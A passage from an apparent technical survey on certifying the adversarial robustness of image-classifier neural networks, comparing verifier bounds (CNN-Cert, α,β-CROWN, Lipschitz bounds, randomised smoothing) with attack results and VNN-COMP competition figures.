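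MaxLin has had the better results in ordinary bound propagation. Xiao and colleagues built all three sets of planes into CNN-Cert's code and tested them on networks with pooling for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. MaxLin's certified radii were 36% to 111% larger than CNN-Cert's and 2% to 49% larger than Ti-Lin's, in similar computing time. The largest gain was on a five-layer MNIST network, where the average ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.01288 with CNN-Cert to 0.02712 with MaxLin. These averages again come from ten images. On Tiny ImageNet the radius rose from 0.00077 to 0.00128, which is about a third of one grey level (1/255), and each image took about three hours.

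Their test also included the LeNet-style network with pooling. MaxLin raised its average certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.0120 to 0.0209, closing more than half of the gap to the 0.0273 that CNN-Cert certified for the version without pooling. In the other two norms, it closed about a third of the gap. A substantial part of the architecture's apparent effect therefore came from looseness in the pooling bound. The rest could come from further looseness or from a real difference between the two networks, which were trained separately.

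Ti-Lin does better than MaxLin in verifiers that split undecided ReLUs into their on and off cases. Once the verifier has split a ReLU, it represents the ReLU's output exactly, so a plane with a large coefficient on that output adds no error. Xiao and colleagues compared the two methods in α,β-CROWN, which splits ReLUs this way, on 13 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was higher with Ti-Lin on nine networks and equal on the other four. On a five-layer MNIST network, it was 85.9% with Ti-Lin, 68.7% with MaxLin and 9.1% with the verifier's own pooling bounds.

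The gain of "up to 78.6%" in the paper's abstract is in percentage points, from a six-layer CIFAR-10 network where certified accuracy rose from 7.1% to 85.7%. That network was tested on only 14 images, so the gain amounts to 11 more certified images. The paper also describes MaxLin and Ti-Lin as complementary and combines them in Hybrid-Lin, which uses MaxLin's plane when the ReLU's upper line is inexact and Ti-Lin's when it is exact.

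*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022), the original version of the Ti-Lin paper, reported gains over CNN-Cert of up to 236%. For a four-layer MNIST network, it gave an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.02569, against 0.01318 for CNN-Cert. The MaxLin paper repeats CNN-Cert's 0.01318 but gives Ti-Lin only 0.01837, and the largest gain over CNN-Cert in the 2025 version of the Ti-Lin paper is 69%. Neither later paper explains the drop. If an error inflated the 2022 radii, they are not valid lower bounds, so the later figures are the ones to use.

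## How far certified bounds lie from attack results

Comparing two verifiers doesn't show how close either one's certified radius is to the minimum distortion, so Boopathy and colleagues also attacked the networks they certified. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD, a related attack that adds an ℓ1 penalty. Like the radii in the previous section, most of the attack results are averages over ten random test images, each with one random target class. The minimum distortion over all possible target classes could only be the same or smaller.

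The small sample of ten images does not explain the gaps below. When Boopathy and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with 100 images, the attack averages changed by at most about 5%. Each network was trained for only ten epochs (passes through the training set), and the code's documentation describes the networks as examples, not particularly optimised for test accuracy.

| Network | Norm | CNN-Cert's lower bound | Attack's upper estimate | Ratio |
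|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | ℓ∞ | 0.0491 | 0.1488 | 3.0 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.1793 | 3.1407 | 17.5 |
| | ℓ1 | 0.3363 | 14.4516 | 43 |
| MNIST, ResNet-2 (two residual blocks) | ℓ∞ | 0.0197 | 0.0348 | 1.8 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0739 | 0.2892 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 5 filters | ℓ∞ | 0.0042 | 0.0229 | 5.5 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0340 | 0.6612 | 19 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.0003 | 0.4773 | about 1,600 |

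In each row, the average minimum distortion lies between the two bounds, so a small ratio limits how far off either bound can be, even without an exact solver. For ResNet-2 in the ℓ∞ norm, neither average can be off by more than a factor of 1.8. A small ratio does not mean the network is robust, though. ResNet-2 has the smallest ratio in the table mainly because the attack found such small perturbations.

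### Which side causes the gap

The ratio of the attack result to the certified bound is the product of two errors, the attack's overshoot above the minimum distortion and the bound's shortfall below it. Separating them requires the exact minimum, which Boopathy and colleagues had for only one case, a fully connected MNIST network with two layers and 20 hidden units. Reluplex gave an average ℓ∞ minimum distortion of 0.0830. The attack found 0.0871, which is 5% too high, while CNN-Cert certified 0.0371, less than half the true value. The certified bound's shortfall therefore accounted for about 92% of the difference between the two results.

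Other exact results are similar. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared exact minimum distortions on small MNIST networks with the bounds from several incomplete verifiers, including Fast-Lin. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best certified bound was less than half the minimum distortion, and the gap grew with depth. As described earlier, the average error of attacks on small networks, measured with exact solvers, is between 2% and 12%.

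CNN-Cert's results on convolutional networks show the same trend with depth. For the MNIST networks with five filters per layer, going from two layers to eight lowered the average certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.0416 to 0.0237, while the attack result rose from 0.1145 to 0.1641. The ratio of attack result to certified radius therefore rose from 2.8 to 6.9, and with 20 filters per layer the eight-layer ratio was 11.6. The true minimum distortions may also differ between these networks, but linear relaxations get looser with every layer, which would produce this pattern. So most of the factor of 3 for the four-layer network probably comes from the verifier too.

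### Why the gap is wider in ℓ2 and ℓ1

The ratios for the four-layer network rise from 3 to 17.5 to 43 as the norm changes. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a reason for the increase under ℓ2 in *SDP-CROWN*. Bound propagation chooses the bounding lines for each ReLU from that unit's own range, so the lines have to hold even if every unit reaches its extreme at once. The pixels can all reach their extremes together under an ℓ∞ budget but not under an ℓ2 budget, where changing one pixel by the full amount leaves the others unchanged. The lines still cover the whole box around the ℓ2 ball, and with n coordinates the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

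A one-layer example shows the size of the effect. The network passes each of n inputs through its own ReLU and adds up the outputs. If every input starts at 0 and the perturbation budget is 1, each ReLU's input z has the range [−1, 1] in all three norms, so the upper line is always (z + 1)/2. The bounds differ only in the last step, which uses the dual norm.

| Norm | True maximum of the sum | Bound from the lines | For n = 100 |
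|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | n | n | 100 against 100 |
| ℓ2 | √n | (n + √n)/2 | 10 against 55 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | (n + 1)/2 | 1 against 50.5 |

The bound is exact for ℓ∞, 5.5 times too high for ℓ2 and about 50 times too high for ℓ1. For the two-input network from the earlier sections, the bound was exact for ℓ1 instead, because the hidden units x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 turn the ℓ1 diamond into a square, so both units can reach their extremes together. In a trained network the weights mix the pixels less regularly, and no simple formula gives the looseness of the bound. Chiu and colleagues prove their factor of at most √n only for a single layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero.

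### Tiny ImageNet

It is unclear whether the verifier also explains the factor of 1,600 on Tiny ImageNet. The certified radius of 0.0003 is suspect because it is less than a tenth of one grey level, but the attack's figure looks just as doubtful, and no exact solver can handle this network.

If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing each by at most 0.5 can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square. The network puts that square in one class, so every photograph it puts in a different class has an untargeted minimum distortion of at most 0.5. The attack's average of 0.4773 is only slightly below that limit. Its task was harder than an untargeted attack, since it had to reach one random class out of 199, but its targets were also random on the CIFAR-10 networks, where it needed only 0.015 to 0.024. A twenty- or thirtyfold increase on photographs with four times as many pixels suggests that the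 search stopped far from the nearest adversarial example. For the network with the 0.4773 average, CLEVER, an estimate without a guarantee, is 0.0056. Boopathy and colleagues report no ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack results for this network, and they don't discuss the ℓ∞ figure.

Together, the two bounds place the smallest change that fools the network between a small fraction of a grey level and about 122 grey levels. This range is too wide to show whether a change of one grey level can fool the network or whether it resists changes of a hundred.

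### Ranking networks by their bounds

People often want a robustness measure to compare networks. A loose bound, though valid, can make that comparison misleading, as it clearly does for the LeNet-style network with and without max pooling.

| Network | ℓ∞ certified | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 certified | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pooling | 0.0120 | 0.1705 | 0.0654 | 5.1327 |
| Without pooling | 0.0273 | 0.1240 | 0.2051 | 3.7831 |

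The network without pooling has a certified ℓ∞ radius 2.3 times that of the pooled network, but the attack succeeds against it with a 27% smaller perturbation. The interval between its certified bound and its attack result, 0.0273 to 0.1240, lies inside the pooled network's interval, so either network could have the larger minimum distortion. The same is true in ℓ2.

A larger certified radius does not reliably indicate a larger minimum distortion, because the radius depends on the verifier as much as on the network. The tighter pooling planes of Xiao and colleagues closed more than half of the ℓ∞ gap between these two networks. Boopathy and colleagues see the difference in certified radii as an insight into architecture and suggest using CNN-Cert to search for more robust networks, but such a search would tend to choose architectures that suit CNN-Cert's relaxations, whether or not they are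 more robust.

Two networks can be ranked when the lower bound for one exceeds the upper estimate for the other. This happens several times in CNN-Cert's results. For example, the four-layer MNIST network has an average certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.0491, while attacks on ResNet-2 and ResNet-3 succeeded with average distortions of 0.0348 and 0.0423. The four-layer network therefore has a larger average minimum distortion than either ResNet on the images and targets tested, even if the verifier is loose and the attack is poor. In ℓ2, the intervals of the three networks overlap, so these results don't determine their order.

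### When a simpler bound beats CNN-Cert

The comparison also included a much older kind of certificate, based on a global Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the scores can change anywhere, not just near one image. Each layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the norm of its weight matrix, and a ReLU never increases that distance. Multiplying the norms gives a limit for the whole network. Dividing an image's margin by the corresponding limit on how fast the margin can change gives a certified radius. The calculation takes well under a millisecond.

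The product is calculated as if every layer stretched the perturbation as much as it can, which rarely happens in all layers at once. On the plain MNIST networks with five filters, the certified ℓ2 radius therefore fell from 0.2574 with two layers to 0.0017 with eight. Boopathy and colleagues describe these bounds as very loose, which is right for most of their networks but not supported by two of their ℓ2 results.

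| MNIST network, 5 filters | CNN-Cert | Global Lipschitz | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 0.1793 | 0.0491 | 3.1407 |
| 4 layers with batch normalisation | 0.0333 | 0.3023 | 0.8678 |
| 2 layers | 0.1572 | 0.2574 | 2.6119 |

For the batch-normalised network, the simple bound is nine times CNN-Cert's. If this bound is valid, the average minimum distortion is at least 0.3023, and CNN-Cert's figure is too small by a factor of at least nine. The attack result is 26 times CNN-Cert's figure, so it is too large by a factor of at most 2.9. The verifier is therefore the main cause of the gap here too, and this comparison shows it without an exact solver.

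The larger ℓ2 bound also implies bounds in the other norms. A perturbation's ℓ2 length never exceeds its ℓ1 length, so the ℓ2 radius of 0.3023 is also a valid ℓ1 radius, five times CNN-Cert's 0.0604. For an image of 784 pixels, the ℓ2 length is at most 28 times the ℓ∞ size, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0108, slightly more than CNN-Cert's 0.0105.

Boopathy and colleagues cite the smaller certified bounds of the network with batch normalisation as a second insight into architecture. If we take the larger certificate for each four-layer network, however, the one with batch normalisation has the larger bound, 0.3023 against 0.1793. The attacks needed larger perturbations on the network without it. One network's interval between certificate and attack result again lies inside the other's, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

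The 0.3023 is uncertain because the Lipschitz calculation runs on a version of the network converted to dense layers, and the bound holds only if that conversion included the rescaling done by batch normalisation. The two-layer network has no batch normalisation, and the simple Lipschitz bound is still larger there. As with the two choices of ReLU slope, a user can compute both bounds and keep the larger for each image.

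### From single images to a test set

The same reasoning applies to accuracy at a fixed radius. For each test image, either the verifier certifies it, the network misclassifies it before or after an attack, or its robustness remains unknown. True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy, and the gap between them is the share of images whose robustness is unknown. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the network still classified 500 correctly after PGD. If a verifier certifies 350 of those, true robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%. If the verifier certified an image that the network misclassified before or after an attack, that would reveal an error in the verifier.

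*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for such intervals on Grad-NN, a fully connected MNIST network with 500 hidden units. It uses two verifiers, one based on linear programming and the other on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that can represent how units depend on each other. The semidefinite verifier is slower but usually tighter. An image counts as certified if either verifier succeeds.

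| ℓ∞ radius | Linear | Semidefinite | Either | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% |

At a radius of 0.15, the certified lower bound and the upper bound from the attack are equal, so exactly 84% of the tested images are robust. Neither an incomplete verifier nor an attack could establish this alone. With only the linear verifier, the interval would have run from 14% to 84%. The semidefinite verifier took over five hours per image on average. At 0.25, the two verifiers certified entirely different images, although a tighter method should in principle certify everything that a looser one does. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge on some inputs.

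Their results also show how a verifier can favour the networks trained for it. Li and colleagues note that robustly trained models need verification by the corresponding method. A second network, LP-NN, has the same architecture, but its training used a linear relaxation. At a radius of 0.1 the linear verifier certified 82% of images for LP-NN and 42% for Grad-NN, which makes LP-NN look about twice as robust. But PGD succeeded on 12% of images for LP-NN, so its true figure is at most 88%, and the semidefinite verifier proved at least 88% for Grad-NN. On these images Grad-NN is at least as robust, and the linear verifier's ranking is wrong. (The semidefinite results listed for LP-NN repeat those of Grad-NN at every radius, down to the running times, so they are best left out of the comparison.)

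For convolutional networks in the ℓ2 norm, Chiu and colleagues report certified accuracy on the first 200 test images, along with the upper limit that PGD attacks place on it. Their largest architecture is ConvLarge. Their own verifier, SDP-CROWN, bounds the ℓ2 ball directly instead of the box around it.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | Global Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
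| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 0% | 77% | 79.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 2.5% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

On the MNIST network, α-CROWN left 168 of the 200 images neither certified nor successfully attacked, while SDP-CROWN left nine. The attack was the same in both cases, so the looseness of α-CROWN's bounds accounts for at least 159 of the 168. The Lipschitz product, which gave very weak bounds on most of CNN-Cert's networks, certified nearly as many images here as SDP-CROWN.

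That success depends on training. Chiu and colleagues retrained all their networks to have a small global Lipschitz bound. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) likewise attributes the success of such bounds to training that makes them tight. The interval is usually wider on networks trained normally. In the ℓ∞ norm on MNIST, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* found certified radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper estimates from PGD.

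## Narrowing the gap: stronger verifiers and networks built to be certified

On small networks, most of the gap between a certified bound and an attack result comes from the verifier. Verifiers have become much tighter since CNN-Cert, mainly by dividing the problem into cases. Other researchers have changed the networks instead, training them so that even loose bounds give useful guarantees.

### The limit on relaxing each unit separately

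Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly cannot give tighter bounds than the convex barrier, which is the bound from the full linear programme with a triangle for each undecided ReLU. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over its range, so the barrier applies to every convex relaxation of single units, including nonlinear ones. If the fast methods' bounds are much looser than the barrier, better optimisation would close most of the gap to attack results.

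In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programmes exactly for normally and robustly trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions were not much better than the fast bounds, and most of the gap to PGD remained. They concluded that the obstacle is the relaxation itself.

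In the two-input network from the earlier sections, the rival class scores ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and both inputs stay between −r and r. The triangles allow a score of 3r, although the real score never exceeds 2r. The bound is loose because the triangles constrain each ReLU separately, and no constraint on a single unit can express how the two outputs are related.

### Optimising the slopes

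A fast method can still get closer to the linear programme's bound by choosing better lower lines. α-CROWN starts from CROWN's slopes of 0 or 1 and adjusts each one between 0 and 1 to raise the bound on the margin.

Suppose that a network has one input x between −1 and 3, and that its margin is 0.5 − x + 2·ReLU(x). The true minimum is 0.5, at x = 0. Replacing the ReLU by its lower line ax gives the following bounds:

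| Slope a | Lower bound on the margin | Lowest value for x in [−1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 − x | −2.5 |
| 1 (CROWN's rule) | 0.5 + x | −0.5 |
| 0.75 (Fast-Lin's rule) | 0.5 + 0.5x | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither fixed rule proves that the margin is positive, but a slope of 0.5 gives the exact answer. With thousands of units, nobody can find the best slopes by hand, so α-CROWN computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to every slope and repeatedly adjusts the slopes in small steps to raise the bound. It can stop at any step because the slopes at each step give a valid bound. It can also optimise the slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds, which narrows the ranges on which the final bound depends.

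Better slopes can't overcome the convex barrier. In the two-input network, the calculation uses only upper lines, so α-CROWN has no slopes to adjust and certifies 1/3, as the older methods do.

### Splitting a unit into its two cases

Branch and bound removes the relaxation error of a ReLU by treating its on and off cases separately. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the procedure as follows:

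1. Compute a fast lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, choose an undecided ReLU and create two subproblems, one where its input is at least zero and one where its input is negative. The ReLU is linear in both.
3. Bound the margin in each subproblem. Discard the subproblems with a positive bound and split the others again.
4. When no subproblems are left, the original problem is proved, because the cases together cover every allowed input.

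For the two-input network at r = 0.4, the search begins with the first ReLU:

| Subproblem | Upper bound on the rival's score | Lower bound on the margin at r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3r | −0.2 |
| First ReLU off | 2r | 0.2 |
| First ReLU on | 3r | −0.2 |
| First on, second on | 2r | 0.2 |
| First on, second off | 2r | 0.2 |

Splitting only the first ReLU leaves the certified radius at 1/3, because when that ReLU is on, the upper bound on the rival's score, (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + r, still reaches 3r at (r, r). By symmetry, splitting only the second ReLU gives the same radius. Splitting both gives a margin of at least 1 − 2r in every case, which is positive for every r below 0.5, the exact minimum distortion.

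The search also needs only three final cases instead of four, because one bound covers both cases in which the first ReLU is off. On larger networks, branch and bound is practical only with savings like this. In the worst case, the number of subproblems still doubles with every undecided unit, as expected from the hardness theorems.

Each split also constrains the ReLU's input z, for example to z ≤ 0, and ignoring this constraint can make the split useless. In the one-input example above, the margin with the ReLU off is 0.5 − x. Bound propagation minimises this over the whole range and gets −2.5 at x = 3, where the ReLU is on. β-CROWN corrects this by adding a term βz, with β ≥ 0, to the expression before minimising. Since z is never positive in the off case, the term can only lower the expression there, so the bound remains valid. Here z = x, and β = 1 turns 0.5 − x into the constant 0.5,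 which is the exact minimum. For the on case, the term is −βz.

β-CROWN optimises these multipliers along with the slopes. It needs no linear-programming solver, so a graphics processor can bound many subproblems in parallel.

A split can make the bound worse when the slopes are optimised, because the optimiser may settle on different slopes afterwards and the new relaxation need not lie inside the old one. Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines these methods. On four of their five networks the bound fell after 0.1% to 0.3% of splits, and on the fifth after 3.4%. Because such falls are rare, their own method splits several units at once and then searches back for the point where the bound turned positive. This reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

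### Cutting planes

Splitting multiplies the number of problems, whereas a cutting plane tightens a single relaxation. It is a linear inequality that holds for every real input but rules out some of the false points that the relaxation allows. For the two-input network, write h1 and h2 for the ReLU outputs. The two upper lines together give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2r. A stronger inequality is also true:

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + r.

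If both ReLUs are on, the left side is 2·x1, which is at most x1 + r because x1 never exceeds r. If only one is on, the left side is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and neither x2 nor −x2 exceeds r. If both are off, the left side is 0, and x1 + r is never negative. Adding this cut lowers the bound on the rival's score from 3r to 2r, which certifies the exact radius of 0.5 without splitting. The convex barrier doesn't limit this cut because it constrains the two units jointly.

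Finding useful cuts is harder in a network with thousands of units. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to arbitrary linear constraints among the units, gives each constraint its own multiplier, and takes its cuts from a mixed-integer programming solver. The solver represents the state of each ReLU by a variable s, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. The relaxation also allows fractions between 0 and 1.

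BICCOS gets its cuts from branch and bound itself. Suppose the search has proved the case where unit 3 is on and unit 7 is off. No adversarial example can have that combination, so BICCOS can safely add the inequality s₃ − s₇ ≤ 0, which excludes only (1, 0). BICCOS also tries to prove the case with fewer units fixed, since a cut that involves fewer units excludes more combinations.

Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, uses the constraints to shrink the region left to search. In the one-input example, the off case would keep only x from −1 to 0, and the ordinary bound would then be exact. The method also tightens intermediate bounds inside each subproblem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's report that Clip-and-Verify cut problem size and running time by over 50%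 on one class of control problems.

### How much current verifiers can prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run each verifier on hardware of equal cost. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN came first. On image classifiers its results were:

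| 2025 benchmark | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Tiny ImageNet, one residual network | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, two small vision transformers | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The residual networks have 17 or 19 convolutional layers, well beyond the ten or so at which Li and colleagues thought linear relaxations would stop certifying any useful radius. However, these networks were already trained with CROWN bounds. For VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, some of the properties let only one pixel change. But the solved fractions understate performance in one respect, because the benchmark designers removed most of the images that a basic CROWN-style bound could certify. The α,β-CROWN team itself designed every benchmark in the table except VGG16.

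α,β-CROWN gave no wrong answers in 2025, but other tools did. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, hides a counterexample in every instance where ordinary attacks have trouble finding it. α,β-CROWN found all 50, while NeuralSAT declared 12 of the instances safe and CORA 18. On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV declared 190 of the 200 instances robust, although α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29. At least 19 of NNV's verdicts therefore conflict with a counterexample. For large networks NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers' official count of errors depended on how much rounding error they tolerated in a counterexample.

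α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances across the competition's 24 regular benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list one of the verifier's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances, up from 129 the year before, though some of that gain may come from a different random choice of images.

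Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances with no wrong answers. It combines known techniques, including optimised slopes and branch and bound. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code, so a competitive verifier no longer takes a specialist team years to write.

Another entry, SuperSimple, shows how much splitting contributes, because it runs PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits a unit. It proved 54 properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which come from the same system as those Katz and colleagues tested with Reluplex. α,β-CROWN proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47, with a time limit of about two minutes per property. Some of these properties originally took days to check. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but these networks have only 300 ReLUs each, so the lack of splitting probably explains most of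 the difference.

### Training with interval bounds

Verifiers do much better on networks trained for verification. Adversarial training computes the loss on an image found by an attack, which gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. Certified training computes the loss from guaranteed lower bounds on the margins, which gives an upper bound on the worst loss. Reducing that upper bound makes the network robust and its robustness easy to prove.

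Training usually computes these margins with interval arithmetic, the loosest of the methods. Researchers found that tighter relaxations train worse networks, even though they overestimate the worst loss by less. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the smoothness and continuity of the interval bounds. With CROWN's rule, for example, a small change in the weights can switch a unit's slope from 0 to 1 and make the bound jump. The gradient does not reflect these jumps, so training steps that follow it can make the loss worse. More recent work finds that tighter relaxations can in principle train more capable networks and tries to make the optimisation easier.

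Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, because it penalises the network for perturbations that exist only in the relaxation. Newer methods therefore mix the two kinds of training. CC-IBP, for example, computes the loss from the margins

(1 − w) · (margin at an adversarial example) + w · (interval lower bound on the margin).

If the attack leaves a margin of 2, the interval bound is −8 and w is 0.1, the loss uses a margin of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1. A small w makes training mostly adversarial but still pushes the network towards weights with tighter bounds. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses instead of the margins. After training, a branch-and-bound verifier certifies the network using much tighter bounds than those used in training.

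De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a second network, the teacher, which has the same architecture but is trained only adversarially. The student network is trained with CC-IBP plus a penalty for differences between its last hidden layer and the teacher's. All the networks below have seven layers, and empirical robust accuracy is their accuracy under AutoAttack. The MTL-IBP figures come from a 2026 competition benchmark, which gives no AutoAttack results.

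| CIFAR-10 training method | ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (the teacher) | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CC-IBP | 2/255 | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
| Adversarial (the teacher) | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CC-IBP | 8/255 | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
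| CC-Dist | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 57.19% | – | 35.49% |

The teachers' certified accuracies cover only the first 500 test images, because branch and bound is so slow on adversarially trained networks. They also give little information about how robust the teachers are. At 8/255 the teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 41.62%, while that of the CC-Dist network lies between 35.05% and 36.40%, so the teacher may well be more robust even though nobody can prove it.

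For the certified networks at 8/255, verification has almost closed the gap, with only 1.35 points between the proved and empirical figures. However, certified training still lowers ordinary accuracy. CC-Dist's ordinary accuracy is 23 points below the teacher's at 8/255 and about 7 points below at 2/255. On larger datasets, both certified and ordinary accuracy are low. At a radius of only 1/255, CC-Dist had a certified accuracy of 27.61% and an ordinary accuracy of 43.86% on Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the figures were 14.12% and 28.62%.

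Verification time limits these results too. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained with MTL-IBP, on which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and ran out of time on 2,994. A wider CIFAR-10 network had the highest share of undecided test images, 14.33% at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the narrower network, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61% if every undecided image is robust. The narrower network's could be at most 72.62%, so these figures don't show which network is more robust.

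### Layers with bounded Lipschitz constants

Another way to avoid expensive verification is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly. As with the global Lipschitz bounds in the previous section, the product of the layers' norms, L, limits how far the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. In the ℓ2 norm, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 · L times the size of the perturbation, which gives

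certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and no case splitting. On ordinary networks the Lipschitz constant L is usually far too large to give a useful bound, so researchers design each layer to have a constant of 1, for example by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length.

ReLUs fit badly into such a design. For example, |x| changes by at most 1 per unit of x, but written with ReLUs as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it has two layers of norm √2. The product of the norms is 2, so the certified radius is half what it should be. Many Lipschitz networks instead use an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs. To compute |x|, the first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, the activation puts the larger value first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both layers now have norm 1, so the bound is exact.

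For the ℓ∞ norm, De Palma names SortNet as the best of these designs. Each of its units shifts its inputs, sorts their absolute values and takes a weighted sum whose absolute weights total at most 1. No score can then change by more than the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation, so the certified radius is half the margin. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet certified about 40% of test images in 2022, and adding generated images to the training data later raised the best result for such networks to about 42%. The ReLU networks above reach only about 35% at this radius, but they do better at 2/255, with 64% to 66% compared with about 57% for SortNet.

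Lipschitz bounds also extend to full-size ImageNet. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu and colleagues (2023) certified about 35% of the test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14).

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks of any size because it does not analyse their layers. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g, which assigns an image x the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel.

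Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for g in the ℓ2 norm. If f predicts the top class on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is more than ½, then g returns the same class everywhere within

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The radius comes from the worst classifier f consistent with the known probability p. For a perturbation δ, this classifier predicts the top class on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and another class on the other side. Moving the image by δ towards that boundary lowers the probability of the top class from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches ½ when ‖δ‖ = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p gives the top class at least this probability after the move, so the radius holds regardless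 of the network's internal structure.

With σ = 0.5, a probability p of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 certifies 1.16. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the image, so p tends to fall.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the procedure estimates it from many noisy copies of the image and uses a statistical lower limit, chosen so that the chance of overestimating p is small, typically 0.1% per image. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, not with certainty. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, the lower limit on p is about 0.99993, which certifies a radius of only 3.8σ. Certifying each image this way takes 100,000 runs of the network. The certificate applies only to g, so the original classifier f may have adversarial examples well inside the certified radius.

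Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a standard 50-layer residual network trained on noisy images. By 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had raised this to 71%, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image, using ready-made models for both steps. A weak attack can make other defences that clean images with a diffusion model look more robust than they are, but it cannot affect this certificate, which depends only on how often the combined system gives the same answer under noise.

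These radii give much weaker guarantees in the ℓ∞ norm. A full-size ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, so the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation can be up to 388 times its ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0013, or a third of one grey level.

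## What attack-agnostic means, and the argument for it

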